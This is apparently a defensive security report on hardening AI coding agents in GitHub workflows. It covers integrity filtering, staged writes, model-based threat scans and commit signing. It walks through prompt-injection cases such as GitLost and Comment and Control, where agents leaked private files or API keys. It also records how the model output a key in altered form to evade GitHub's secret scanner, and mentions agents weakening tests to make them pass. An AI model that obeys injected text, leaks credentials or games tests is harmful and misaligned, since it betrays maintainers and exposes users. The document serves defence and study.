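### Keeping a contributor's text apart from instructions

Once a run has started, the first thing to protect is the harness's own instructions. The Claude Code action counters configuration-file injection by restoring trusted files from the base branch. This protects only the files on its list, and vendors keep adding kinds of file that can steer an agent.

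A workflow can get a similar result by checking out the base branch at the top of the workspace and putting the contributor's copy in a subdirectory. The harness starts at the top, loads the project's guidance and treats everything below as material to read. Before relying on this, an engineer has to confirm that the harness does not also load guidance files from subdirectories. The layout also does not stop the contributor's build scripts from running if the agent builds the contributor's copy.

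A maintainer can approve a GitHub issue or comment without seeing all of its text, because HTML comments don't appear on the rendered page and some Unicode characters are invisible. Stripping this hidden text before the agent reads the issue or comment limits the agent to what the maintainer could see, but it doesn't remove instructions in the visible text.

An agent that receives only an issue's number, as Wang and colleagues recommend, still reads a stranger's sentences when it fetches the issue. Anthropic's triage workflow passed only the number, but RyotaK's attack worked. GitHub's standard command for viewing an issue accepts a web address as well as a number, and a fooled agent could use the address to send a secret to an outside server. Anthropic wrote a wrapper for the command that accepts exactly one number.

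The main benefit of passing the agent an issue number is that the issue's text arrives through a tool call, where other software can inspect or remove it. But the agent reads the issue at the time of that call, and the text may have changed since the maintainer saw it.

### Comments that arrive after approval

Anthropic's rule against later edits was meant to deal with this drawback. In *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* (August 2026), Jha, of the security company CodeAnt AI, examined workflows that start when somebody applies a label and reported that the rule could use the wrong time.

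The action checked the person named in the original event to decide whether the run could proceed. To decide which comments were old enough to include, it also needed the time the label was applied. It took that time from the newest event in the issue's history that applied a label of the same name, no matter who had caused it, rather than from the original event.

GitHub's triage role lets a collaborator comment and manage labels but not push code. In Jha's test, a maintainer applied the label at 10:01. A collaborator with the triage role posted a comment at 10:02, then removed the label and put it back at 10:03. The collaborator's attempt to start a run failed the write-access check, as it should. But the maintainer's run was still preparing its prompt, and it used 10:03 as the cutoff for comments, so it included the one from 10:02.

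The comment contained only a value, with no instruction. The maintainer's task asked Claude to copy the latest such value into a file, commit it and push it, and Claude did so in every run with the moved cutoff. When Jha left out the second labelling or used a different label, the action excluded the comment and no file appeared. Jha used local repositories and a local stand-in for the model service, so the test establishes the path through the action's code but provides little evidence about a live model. However, the model only had to do what the maintainer had asked, so training against prompt injection would not have prevented this.

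Anthropic rated the flaw High, at 7.5 out of 10. Exploiting it required a label-triggered workflow, a collaborator with the triage role, good timing and a task in which the added text mattered. As of 24 August, Jha knew of no confirmed fixed version. The recommended fix is to carry the identity of the authorised event through the whole run, so that the same event determines both who started the run and which comments the agent may read.

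GitHub Agentic Workflows has an optional setting that locks an issue while the agent works on it. The lock begins with the run's first job, so the issue stays unlocked for a short time after the triggering event. The setting silently skips pull requests because GitHub's interface for issues cannot lock them.

### Filtering by the author's standing

GitHub's most developed control on what an agent may read is integrity filtering, part of the same product. A gateway between the agent and GitHub assigns one of five integrity levels to each issue, comment or pull request that a tool call returns. It removes items below the workflow's minimum level and logs each removal. The level depends on the author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has endorsed the item, not on the item's wording.

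| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a public project's own branches; everything in private repositories; trusted bots and users |
| unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Items by people with no history in the project |
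| blocked | Items by users on the block list, which the gateway always removes |

Public repositories get a minimum of "approved" unless the author sets a different one, and private repositories get no filter. Maintainers can promote a stranger's issue by adding an approval label or, if they enable the feature, by reacting with a thumbs-up or a heart. A refusal label or a thumbs-down demotes an item.

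These endorsements may be too convenient. A maintainer who gives a bug report a thumbs-up out of courtesy also clears it for the agent. The label applies to the issue rather than to the text the maintainer read, so the issue would presumably stay approved if its author edited it. Collaborators count as approved even if they lack permission to write code, so the comment in Jha's test would have passed the default filter.

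The gateway acts on what tool calls return. Text that a workflow inserts directly into the prompt appears to bypass the gateway, and this is a better reason to pass an issue's number rather than its text than any effect on the model.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, explains the theory behind the design, called decentralized information flow control. Every item and every agent carries two sets of tags, one for secrecy (where the data came from) and one for integrity (how far to trust it). Write S and I for an item's sets, and Sₐ and Iₐ for the agent's, where Iₐ is the minimum the agent requires. Two rules then govern every exchange:

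- The agent may read an item only if S ⊆ Sₐ and I ⊇ Iₐ.
- The agent may write to an item only if S ⊇ Sₐ and I ⊆ Iₐ.

The integrity half of the first rule is the filter described above. The secrecy half of the second rule would stop an agent that may read a private repository from writing to a public page, because the page lacks the private repository's tag. GitHub Next acknowledges that the product tracks secrecy but does not yet enforce it, so the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories. The filter also cannot help if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account.

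### One public issue and a private repository

GitLost was a leak of this kind. Noma Security disclosed it in July 2026, and InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow Noma tested. The agent started when somebody assigned an issue, read the title and body, and could reply with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An outsider only had to open an issue containing instructions in the public repository and wait for it to be assigned. The agent followed the instructions, fetched a file from a private repository and published its contents in a comment.

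A check on who started the run would not have helped, because a project's own members assign its issues. Stripping hidden text would probably not have helped either, because Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes an ordinary-looking issue. Integrity filtering might have removed a stranger's issue, but InfoQ does not report the workflow's minimum integrity level or whether the text passed through the gateway.

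Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured, while The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports Noma's view that no change to the code can fix the flaw. Noma has a point about the model, since some well-phrased request may always get past it. But the leak also needed access to private repositories and a public place to write, and a team can remove either one. GitHub has a setting that limits which repositories an agent may read, but by default it allows every repository the agent's token can access. An ordinary job token can access only the job's own repository, so somebody must have supplied a broader one. Enforcing the secrecy half of the write rule in code would also have blocked the comment, no matter how thoroughly the issue had fooled the model.

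### What strict gates cost

These gates often exclude the people the agent was meant to serve. Outside contributors to public projects already miss the automatic review that colleagues get, because pull requests from forks run without the model key. A triage agent with GitHub's default filter cannot read a newcomer's bug report until a maintainer endorses it. Lowering the minimum to "unapproved" admits people who have contributed before but still excludes people reporting their first bug.

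Projects let people without write access start an agent partly because some workflows depend on it. According to a comment in Anthropic's official triage example, the workflow needed the wildcard setting to handle issues opened by these users. The setting was dangerous, but without it the agent would have skipped most of the issues it was supposed to sort.

Approving items one at a time is safer, but it uses up the time the agent was supposed to save, because a maintainer who has read an issue closely enough to vouch for it could usually have labelled it too. GitHub's guidance instead sets the minimum level by what the agent does: "merged" or "approved" for agents that review or change code, "unapproved" for community triage, and "none" for jobs such as spam detection, provided that nobody applies the agent's output without reviewing it.

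## Limits on credentials, network access and writes

An agent that helps with issues filed by strangers has to read untrusted text. For those runs, engineers do best to assume that the text has already misled the agent. The damage then depends on which credentials the agent can access, where it can send data and what it can change.

Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) recommends a rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two. An agent that reads untrusted input may either have access to secrets or be able to change things and communicate externally, but not both. Taken literally, this forbids the ordinary triage agent, which reads a stranger's issue, runs in an environment that holds a model API key, and posts a comment. Much of the engineering in this area tries to let agents produce comments and commits without giving them the credentials normally required.

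### Job tokens, apps and short-lived credentials

In Anthropic's sample review workflow, the job token can only read code, issues and pull requests. The workflow also includes the `id-token: write` permission, which lets the job request an identity token from GitHub, a signed statement identifying the job's repository and workflow. Despite its name, this permission gives no write access to the repository.

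Claude can still post comments from this workflow, because the action acts as the Claude GitHub App by default. Whoever installs the app grants all 13 of its permissions:

| Access | The action relies on | Other Claude products may use |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Contents, Issues, Pull requests | Actions, Checks, Discussions, Repository hooks, Workflows |
| Read | | Administration, Members, Merge queues, Metadata, Statuses |

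Write access to workflows lets the app change the pipeline's definition, and write access to repository hooks lets it change where GitHub sends event notifications. If Anthropic later requests a new permission, GitHub asks the account's owner to approve it, and the installation keeps its old permissions until the owner does.

A team that wants to grant only the three permissions in the middle column can create its own GitHub App. That app works only for the action, so a team that also uses Anthropic's Code Review or its automatic fixes still needs the official one. The team also has to store the custom app's private key, a long-lived credential that would be valuable to an attacker.

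The checkout step can leave another credential where the agent can read it. By default, it saves the job token in a file on the runner's disk so that later git commands can use it. Any process that can read the file can use the token until the job ends. Setting `persist-credentials` to false prevents this, but a later step that pushes commits must then supply its own credential.

If an Anthropic API key leaks, deleting it from GitHub's settings does not revoke it, so someone also has to delete it in Anthropic's console. Anthropic's action can avoid a stored key by using workload identity federation, which exchanges GitHub's identity token for access to Claude under a service account. The action supports similar arrangements for models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

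Federation leaves no permanent key in the repository for an attacker to steal. It does less to protect the run, because the runner still holds a working credential and the job can still request identity tokens. RyotaK's attack on the action targeted the credentials that the action exchanges for a GitHub token, so removing the stored model key would not have stopped the attack.

### Hiding secrets on the runner

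The harness needs the model key, but the shell commands that the model requests usually don't. Harnesses therefore remove secrets from the environment variables they pass to subprocesses, the separate programs they start. According to Anthropic's release notes for version 1.0.77 of its action, Claude Code automatically strips Anthropic and cloud credentials from shell commands, hooks and local MCP servers in workflows that admit people without write access. The main Claude process keeps the credentials for its own calls to the model.

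Microsoft found that Claude's file-reading tool could still read the key that Anthropic had removed from the shell. Claude's shell commands ran in a sandbox with a cleaned environment, but the file-reading tool ran inside the main process, and Linux makes each process's environment available as a file. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by making the tool refuse to read sensitive files of this kind.

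Two other defences failed in the same laboratory test. The model did not refuse to reveal a credential, and GitHub's secret scanner did not redact it. Microsoft's researchers got the model to output the key in an altered form that the scanner did not recognise. A scanner that looks for known values or patterns is a weak defence against an agent that can rewrite text, although it still catches accidental leaks.

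The automatic stripping also applies only when a workflow admits people without write access. If a maintainer asks Claude to look at a stranger's issue, the agent is exposed to the same text, but the release notes do not include that case in the automatic setting.

Codex has a similar filter, described in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026). It starts with all environment variables, a core set or none, then by default removes those whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. Users can instead list the variables to keep, which is safer because a filter on names would miss a database address that contains a password.

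All these filters are meant to hide a secret from one part of a machine while another part uses it. Anthropic's fix closed the path Microsoft found, but the key stayed in the process that runs the file-reading tool. Moving the key to a separate container removes the need to find every such path.

### Containers, firewall and a locked workflow

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows system so that agents would have no access to secrets. It built the system in three layers, each meant to limit the damage if the one above fails.

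The lowest layer is the runner's virtual machine and its containers. The agent runs in one container, and trusted software runs in others. When the agent calls its model, the request goes to a proxy that holds the key. When it reads an issue, the request goes through a gateway to a separate GitHub tool server, which holds the GitHub token. Other web traffic must pass through a firewall that checks the destination against a list of allowed domains.

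The proxy prevents the model key from being copied but not from being misused. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate callers, because any code in the agent's container can send requests through it. A tricked agent can therefore still make model requests at the owner's expense.

Isolated coding agents still need compilers, scripts and the project's other tools, and many agents break in a bare container. Reinstalling these tools there would take extra setup and require allowing access to more domains. GitHub instead exposes parts of the runner's file system to the agent, mostly read-only, and hides selected paths.

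The home directory is an exception, since GitHub describes a mode that mounts it with write access. Command-line tools often store login details there, so a workflow that signs in to a package registry before the agent starts may make a credential accessible to the agent again.

The middle layer is declared configuration. An author writes a Markdown file containing the task and a header of settings, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow, the lock file. The compiler rejects invalid settings and pins third-party actions to exact commits, so the action code that runs cannot change unless the workflow does. In strict mode, the default, it also rejects write permissions for the agent's job and wildcard domains in the firewall's list.

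GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) adds a check that the settings still match a hash recorded at compilation. The check catches edits made without recompiling. It cannot stop an attacker who controls the repository and can replace both the settings and the hash, so GitHub also recommends branch protection and code review.

The specification states the central claim about permissions formally:

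`∀ t ∈ [agent_start, agent_end]: permissions(agent_process, t) ∩ {issues:write, pull-requests:write, …} = ∅`

The claim is that the agent has no permission to write to GitHub at any time during its run. An engineer can check most of this by reading the lock file, without predicting how the model will behave. However, an earlier step could leave behind a token that allows writes, so the engineer also has to check the running environment.

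### How a requested write reaches GitHub

An agent that cannot write to GitHub would be of little use for triage or coding, so the top layer handles its writes. To open an issue, for example, the agent calls a tool with a title and a body. The tool server checks the format and adds the request to a file, without changing anything on GitHub yet.

When the agent finishes, a step masks any known secret values in the run's files, and the job uploads the requests. A separate job with write permission downloads them and, for each one, follows a fixed order:

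| Stage | What happens | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format | Checks that the request has the required fields | Reject the request |
| 2. Number | Counts requests of each type against the author's cap | Reject the batch |
| 3. Cleaning | Removes dangerous patterns from titles, bodies and other text | Reject text that it cannot make safe |
| 4. Links | Compares web addresses with the allowed domains, if the author set any | Redact the address |
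| 5. Repository | Checks any request to write to another repository against a list | Reject the request |
| 6. References | Connects the request to the issues or other items it mentions | Reject the request |
| 7. Write | Calls GitHub's interface | Report an error |

The workflow's author also chooses which types of write to offer. If a workflow allows three new issues and the agent requests four, the job creates none. Without a list of permitted repositories, the job can write only to its own repository. Each writing job should have only the permissions for its type of write, so a job that creates issues cannot push code. The specification also requires each new item to link to the run that created it, which helps a maintainer trace a bad comment.

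GitHub applies the network list to both the firewall and the links in text, so an author who adds a domain to let the agent download test data also allows links to that domain.

Fixed checks can control the type, number and destination of writes, but they can't determine whether a code change is a good idea. Microsoft saw an attacker use an issue agent on a copy of a documentation project. The agent could search and read files and open pull requests. The attacker disguised an issue as a feature request, which led the agent to add hidden code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had merged the pull request, that code would have stolen session tokens from the site's visitors. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing the method on the copy before using it elsewhere.

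GitHub's staged writes would probably have let this through if the author allowed one pull request per run, since the request had the right type and number and stayed in the repository. The cleaning stage applies to text such as titles and bodies, but the harmful code was in the proposed change, so the only remaining checks would have been a code scan and a human reviewer.

Passing work from the agent to trusted software creates its own weak point. According to GitHub's specification, the component that prepares commits uses a GitHub token in a workspace that the agent can write to. A tricked agent could plant a fake repository there and lead the component to the wrong directory. To prevent this, the component first checks a list of repositories fixed at compile time, and otherwise searches only inside the workspace, using a command that does not run the workspace's code.

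A diagram in the same specification shows the tool server with no access to GitHub's interface, which is hard to reconcile with a server that holds a token and pushes commits. The specification is a working draft, so a team that bases an assurance claim on the separation should check where the token is in the version it runs.

### What the model-based scan adds

Before the writing jobs start, another job uses a model to check whether the agent's output looks malicious. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes this scan, which is on by default whenever a workflow uses staged writes. The model receives the workflow's prompt, the requested writes and any code changes, and returns true or false for each of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. Any "true" result, or a crash in the scan, blocks all the writes.

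This scan might have caught the hidden code in Microsoft's example, which no check on types or numbers could. But it provides weaker evidence than the fixed checks do. An engineer can read the code that counts issues and test it at the limit, whereas the scan relies on a model to recognise an attack. By default, the scan uses the same model engine that the attack has already fooled. The scanner may also read the attacker's words, because the agent can copy them into its output.

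Authors can choose a different engine for the scan, add conventional scanners that search for credentials or risky code, or turn the scan off. The scan can count in an assurance argument as one more chance to catch an attack, but the claim that an agent cannot push code should not depend on it.

Added scanners need testing too. GitHub's documentation includes an example that uses Llama Guard, a model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe". The script allows the writes if the answer contains "safe". Since "unsafe" also contains "safe", the script would allow output that Llama Guard had flagged. One test with a known bad example would reveal the mistake.

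### Secrets that leave through GitHub

A firewall around a GitHub agent normally has to let it reach GitHub, where a hijacked agent can easily post a stolen key in a public comment. In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack that exploits this weakness, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked against agents from three vendors.

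In Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, a pull request's title led the agent to run commands and disclose credentials in a review finding or the run's log. Guan obtained a full API key from Google's Gemini CLI action through an issue's title and comments. For GitHub's Copilot agent, hidden text in an issue bypassed the filter on environment variables and the network firewall. This attack required someone to assign the issue to Copilot first, whereas the other two could start automatically.

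All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw critical and blocked one command, which lists running processes. Google added instructions to the system prompt. GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle against Anthropic's agent, though he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

Google's change depends on the model following one set of instructions over another, and it leaves the agent with the same tools. Anthropic's change is somewhat firmer because code enforces it, but an agent with a shell often has more than one way to find a secret. Neither change removes the credentials from the agent's environment. The separate containers in GitHub Agentic Workflows protect better against this attack because the agent never has access to the key and so cannot put it in a comment.

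The vendors' products also have different defaults. When OpenAI released the Codex action in 2025, its default sandbox let commands write in the workspace but blocked their network access. The action kept the model's API key in a local proxy and removed the agent's administrator rights, because an agent with those rights could have read the key from the proxy's memory. Any direct write to GitHub depended on the token that the workflow's author supplied.

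Copilot's coding agent launched the same year with a firewall, and GitHub let it push only to branches it had created. A person also had to approve workflow runs on its changes. These restrictions protect the main branch well, but the agent can still leak a secret through a comment or a pushed branch.

The Gemini CLI action leaves more of these limits to the workflow's author. Daelman and Guan both extracted the model key from Gemini workflows, and the one Daelman attacked also exposed a job token with write access. Strict tool and permission settings would have limited the harm. In this comparison, for a project that processes strangers' text, blocking network access matters less than whether the agent can both read a secret and write somewhere public.

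### A cache shared with the release workflow

Limits on one workflow can fail if it shares resources with another. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of the package for Cline, an open-source coding agent. The weak point was a workflow in which an agent sorted new issues. It had few privileges and could not publish a package, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published releases.

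Workflows use caches so they don't download the same packages on every run. At the time, workflows on a repository's default branch could share cached files even if their job tokens had very different permissions. An outsider who took control of the triage agent could therefore plant files that the release workflow would later restore and run alongside its publishing credentials. Checking only the triage workflow's permissions would not have revealed this path.

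The simplest fix is for the release workflow to build from scratch without using caches. This makes releases slower, but few projects publish so often that a few extra minutes matter. Short-lived publishing credentials also help, because an attacker cannot use them after they expire, but they do not stop planted code from running during the release.

GitHub Agentic Workflows gives its agents caches to use as memory between runs, with a separate cache for each integrity level used to filter what an agent reads. An agent that reads strangers' issues cannot write to the cache of one that reads only merged work, though information may pass in the other direction. If the author changes the filtering policy, the next run starts with a fresh cache.

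GitHub acknowledges that an attacker who controls the runner could alter the stored data directly. These rules also cover only the agents' own memory, so a project that adds a well-isolated triage agent still has to check whether its older release workflow restores files that less trusted workflows can write.

### One triage agent under every limit

Suppose a public project uses GitHub Agentic Workflows to sort new issues. The workflow's author lets the agent read issues from newcomers, add labels from a fixed list and post one comment. No earlier step has left credentials on the runner, and the GitHub token can read only this repository. A stranger then opens an issue whose text completely misleads the agent.

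The agent first looks for credentials, but its job has no write permission, the GitHub token is in another container and the model key is in the proxy. The agent tries to contact the attacker's server, but the firewall blocks the address. It cannot push code because the workflow's author gave it no tool for that.

The agent then requests 20 comments, and the writing job rejects them all because the cap is one. A request to comment on another repository also fails. If the agent requests a single comment with a link to a malicious site, the job removes the link unless the author has allowed the domain. The model-based scan may also block the comment, but the other limits apply even if it doesn't.

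Some harm remains:

- The agent can choose a wrong label from the permitted list, perhaps hiding a serious security report among routine requests.
- It can post one false or offensive comment under the project's automated account. A plain sentence telling users to turn off a safety feature contains no forbidden link.
- It can waste money on model calls until the run ends.
- It can prevent its own useful work. Since too many requests cause the whole batch to fail, an attacker whose issue is part of a nightly batch could stop the agent from labelling everybody else's.
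- It can mislead later runs at the same integrity level if the author gives the agent memory between runs.
- It can exploit an unknown flaw in the containers, the firewall or the virtual machine. GitHub's design depends on these parts working and does not cover leaks through hidden signals such as timing.

Most projects can probably accept these harms from a labelling agent, because a maintainer can correct a label or delete a comment. The risk is greater if the author gives the agent a token that can read private repositories. A comment could then disclose their contents, as in GitLost, even though the agent held no credential it could steal.

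GitHub's October 2026 specification describes a default guard against sending private data to public places, which authors cannot turn off in strict mode. However, the specification applies the guard to private workflows, so it may not cover GitLost, which began in a public repository. If the token were limited to that one repository, it would not matter whether the guard applied.

Letting the agent open pull requests adds a more serious risk. The fixed checks can limit the agent to one pull request, but they cannot establish that the code in that pull request is safe to merge.

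## Identity, signing and approval of automated commits

Before merging an agent's code, a project needs to know whose work it is so that it can stop people from approving their own changes. The code has at least two possible authors, the software that wrote it and the person who asked for it.

### Author, committer and co-author

A Git commit contains a snapshot of the project's files, a pointer to the previous commit, a message and two identities. The author is whoever wrote the change. The committer is whoever created the commit, perhaps a maintainer who applied somebody else's patch. Each identity includes a name and an email address, which Git copies from the user's settings without checking.

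Anyone can therefore write a commit in an agent's name. safnet (2025), a developer's blog, describes finding the identity of GitHub's Copilot agent in a repository's history and using it for a new commit, which then looked like Copilot's work. The fake had no "Verified" badge, but Copilot did not sign its genuine commits at the time either, so the missing badge did not show that the commit was fake.

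Coding agents differ in how their commits are attributed. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent) is the author of its own commits, and the person who requested the work is the co-author. The Claude Code action normally works through the Claude GitHub App, so its changes appear under a bot account. An agent on a developer's own computer usually commits with the developer's settings, so the history shows only the developer's name unless the tool adds a line about itself.

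A co-author line is only text at the end of the commit message. On Copilot's commits, it is fairly good evidence of who started the task, because GitHub records which account did so. When an agent commits with ordinary git commands, the model may have written the line itself, and the person named may never have seen the change.

Some runs have no requester. When Copilot runs on a schedule or in response to an event, GitHub attributes the resulting pull request to whoever created the automation. That person may have set it up months earlier and may know nothing about the change.

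### What a verified signature proves

To sign a commit, software uses a private key and the commit's contents to produce a signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. The contents include the snapshot, the author and committer identities, and the message, so altering any of them afterwards makes the check fail. GitHub marks a commit "Verified" when it can confirm the signature cryptographically, according to its *About commit signature verification*.

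A verified signature therefore proves that something with access to a particular key produced this exact commit. When an app commits through GitHub's API, GitHub can sign on the app's behalf, and the signature then shows that the request used the app's credentials. It doesn't show that the code works, that anybody asked for it, or that the agent was following its operator rather than instructions in a stranger's issue. In the case Microsoft described, where an issue led an agent to hide malicious code in a documentation page, a signature on the commit would have been valid. A thief with a stolen app token could probably obtain valid signatures too.

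GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) claims only that a signature gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. Many projects accept only signed commits, and before the agent began signing in April 2026, they could not use it without relaxing that rule. The safnet blogger had to switch the rule off to accept Copilot's work.

Anthropic made commit signing optional in version 0.0.31 of its Claude Code action, released in July 2025. According to the release notes, reproduced in devops-actions' *Claude Code Action Official* (2025), the change let Claude use normal git commands, which work better with a project's pre-commit hooks (scripts that git runs before it accepts a commit). *Claude Code Action*, a copy of the action's repository, describes a later change that added a second way to sign commits.

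| Setting | How Claude commits | Who signs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Ordinary git commands | Nobody | Anyone can imitate the commits |
| `use_commit_signing` | Tools that call GitHub's API | GitHub, for the app | Claude cannot use git's full range of operations |
| `ssh_signing_key` | Ordinary git commands | The holder of an SSH key that the team supplies | The private key has to be on the runner |

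If a team sets both options, the SSH key takes precedence. Signing with the key allows operations such as rebasing, which rewrites a series of commits on top of newer code. The team must also enter the bot's name and ID number in the action's settings, or GitHub will not mark the commits as verified.

The action stores the SSH key in a file that only its owner can read, but an agent whose commands run under the same account could still read it. A stolen key works until somebody removes it from GitHub. Signing through the API leaves no such key on the runner, so it is probably the better choice for teams that want reliable attribution and don't need rebasing.

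### Tracing a commit to its run and a package to its commit

Provenance is a verifiable record of who or what produced a commit or a build, from which inputs and by which process. A signature partly identifies the producer. To document the process, GitHub added a link in each Copilot coding agent commit message to the log of the session that produced the commit (*Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026).

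A reviewer who finds an unexplained change can follow the link and see which files the agent opened and which tools it used. The log also includes the model's account of its reasoning, but that account can be wrong, so the tool calls are better evidence. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, users can archive these sessions but not delete them, which makes the record more useful to an auditor. Many projects combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, and they need to check that the combined commit message still includes the link.

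A build attestation links a commit to the software built from it. The build platform signs a statement that identifies a package by its hash and names the source and process that produced it. Users can then check that the package came from the project's repository. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, gives the example of The Great Suspender, which an attacker published from something other than its stated source. An attestation would have let users detect the switch.

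If a project merges a malicious commit, though, the platform will build it faithfully and sign a true statement about it. Version 1.2 of the standard, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, added a source track to deal with threats in the writing, reviewing and management of code. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

| Level | What the project must do | What an outsider can then verify |
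|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system | Which exact revision they have |
| 2 | Preserve each branch's history and issue a tamper-resistant record of every change | Who changed the branch, and when |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules continuously | That those rules applied to every change |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | That nobody changed the code alone |

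At level 3, a team that disables a rule can claim it again only from the first revision after restoring it. For example, a project that switched off its signing requirement for an afternoon to admit one agent's pull request would need a new start date for its claim to enforce signing.

### Why an agent cannot be the second reviewer

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An agent therefore cannot count as one of the two reviewers at level 4.

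Under this definition, either one trusted person uploads a change and another reviews it, or two trusted people review it. A change uploaded by an agent can meet the requirement only in the second way, so an agent's pull request needs two human reviewers where a colleague's needs one. Asking an agent for a change doesn't make someone its uploader, because level 4 requires two people to agree to the change, and someone who typed a one-line request has not agreed to code they haven't read.

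SLSA allows exceptions for "trusted robots", which may merge changes that two people have not reviewed. Its examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or its code. Applying the exception to a coding agent that reads text from outsiders would defeat the exception's purpose, because an outsider who writes an issue may change what the agent does. Such an agent could still meet the condition as worded, since the outsider does not change its code.

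Level 4 also does little to ensure good review. Better code quality is one of the level's stated aims, but SLSA only recommends that reviewers cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. SLSA's format for publishing a project's level still includes only levels 0 to 3, apparently by oversight.

### Merge rules for agents

A project on GitHub enforces review by protecting its main branch, so that changes can arrive only through a pull request that meets set conditions. Requiring one approval from anybody is weak protection when agents have their own accounts. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, advises customers to require approval from a named team of only humans, and to give agents no administrator rights or permission to bypass the rules. GitHub offers this team requirement only for repositories owned by an organisation. A separate repository setting controls whether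 workflows may approve pull requests with the job token, and projects that run agents have good reason to leave it off.

The human-only team has one serious weakness because, as Charlie Labs points out, GitHub cannot distinguish an agent that uses a person's account or token from that person. If a developer on the team gives a local agent their own GitHub login, the agent can approve changes as that developer.

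A CODEOWNERS file assigns people or teams to paths in the repository, and GitHub can require an owner to approve any change to those paths. Workflow files need an owner because they control what later runs may do. Tests need one because an agent told to make a failing test pass can do so by weakening the test. The CODEOWNERS file itself also needs an owner, as do guidance files such as CLAUDE.md. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the base branch, so a pull request cannot remove its own required reviewers, but once merged it could remove those of later pull requests. Any one of a path's owners can approve a change, so if an agent account belongs to an owning team, its approval could meet the requirement without human review.

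Agents often push more commits after a review, perhaps to make a small correction a reviewer requested. If the earlier approval still stands, the project may merge code that no person has seen. GitHub can dismiss approvals whenever new commits arrive, and SLSA's level 4 requires the approval to cover the final revision. After a dismissal, reviewers have to look again even if the agent has only corrected punctuation.

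GitHub does not let the author of a pull request approve it. An agent creates a loophole, because a person can ask it for a change and then approve the resulting pull request. GitHub closed this loophole for Copilot by not counting the requester's approval. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, another reviewer must approve the pull request before anyone can merge it. The same restriction applies to the creator of an automation.

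The cloud agent cannot approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own draft pull requests as ready for review. By default, a person must approve workflow runs on its changes, and GitHub tells that person to check any edits to workflow files especially closely. A project can turn this approval step off, but the agent's code then runs in the pipeline before anyone has read it.

With another vendor's agent, the project may have to enforce the ban on self-approval itself, using a script that must pass before GitHub allows a merge. The script would identify who started the agent's run and check that somebody else has approved the pull request. It has to take the requester's name from GitHub's record of the event, because the agent could write anything in a co-author line. It also has to run from the base branch, because otherwise the pull request could change the script.

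Approval to merge can be separate from approval to deploy. GitHub can hold a deployment job, and withhold its secrets from the runner, until a named person approves it. This lets a second person stop a bad change after a hurried merge. It also protects the publishing credentials if an agent starts a release workflow.

Automatic merging is safe only if the branch's merge requirements are adequate. When a user turns it on, GitHub merges the pull request as soon as it meets those requirements. If they include a human approval, the feature only saves someone from merging by hand, but an agent's change can reach the main branch without anyone looking at it if the only requirement is passing tests.

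### What happened when the volume doubled

All these rules depend on reviewers having time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed mid-sized software firm where the amount of work to review grew much faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

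The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI tools may not have caused all of it. After controlling for company-wide changes in each month, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to the tools. Reviewers still had to handle all the additional pull requests.

If each developer's review time stays fixed at T while the number of pull requests rises from N to 2.09N, the time available for each one falls from T/N to T/(2.09N), or about 48% of what it was. A change that used to get 20 minutes would get less than ten. The company's totals give almost the same result, because volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

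The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the time available per changed line fell to roughly 27 percent of its earlier level (0.48 × 35/61).

The company coped mostly by having people review less of the code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
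| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Skipping human review on some changes relieved part of the pressure. With people reviewing 68 percent of pull requests instead of 89 percent, and the same total time for review, each pull request they still reviewed would get about 63 percent of the time it got before. But the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment.

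The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues regard as a slight decline. The share of reverts, which undo earlier changes, also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled change.

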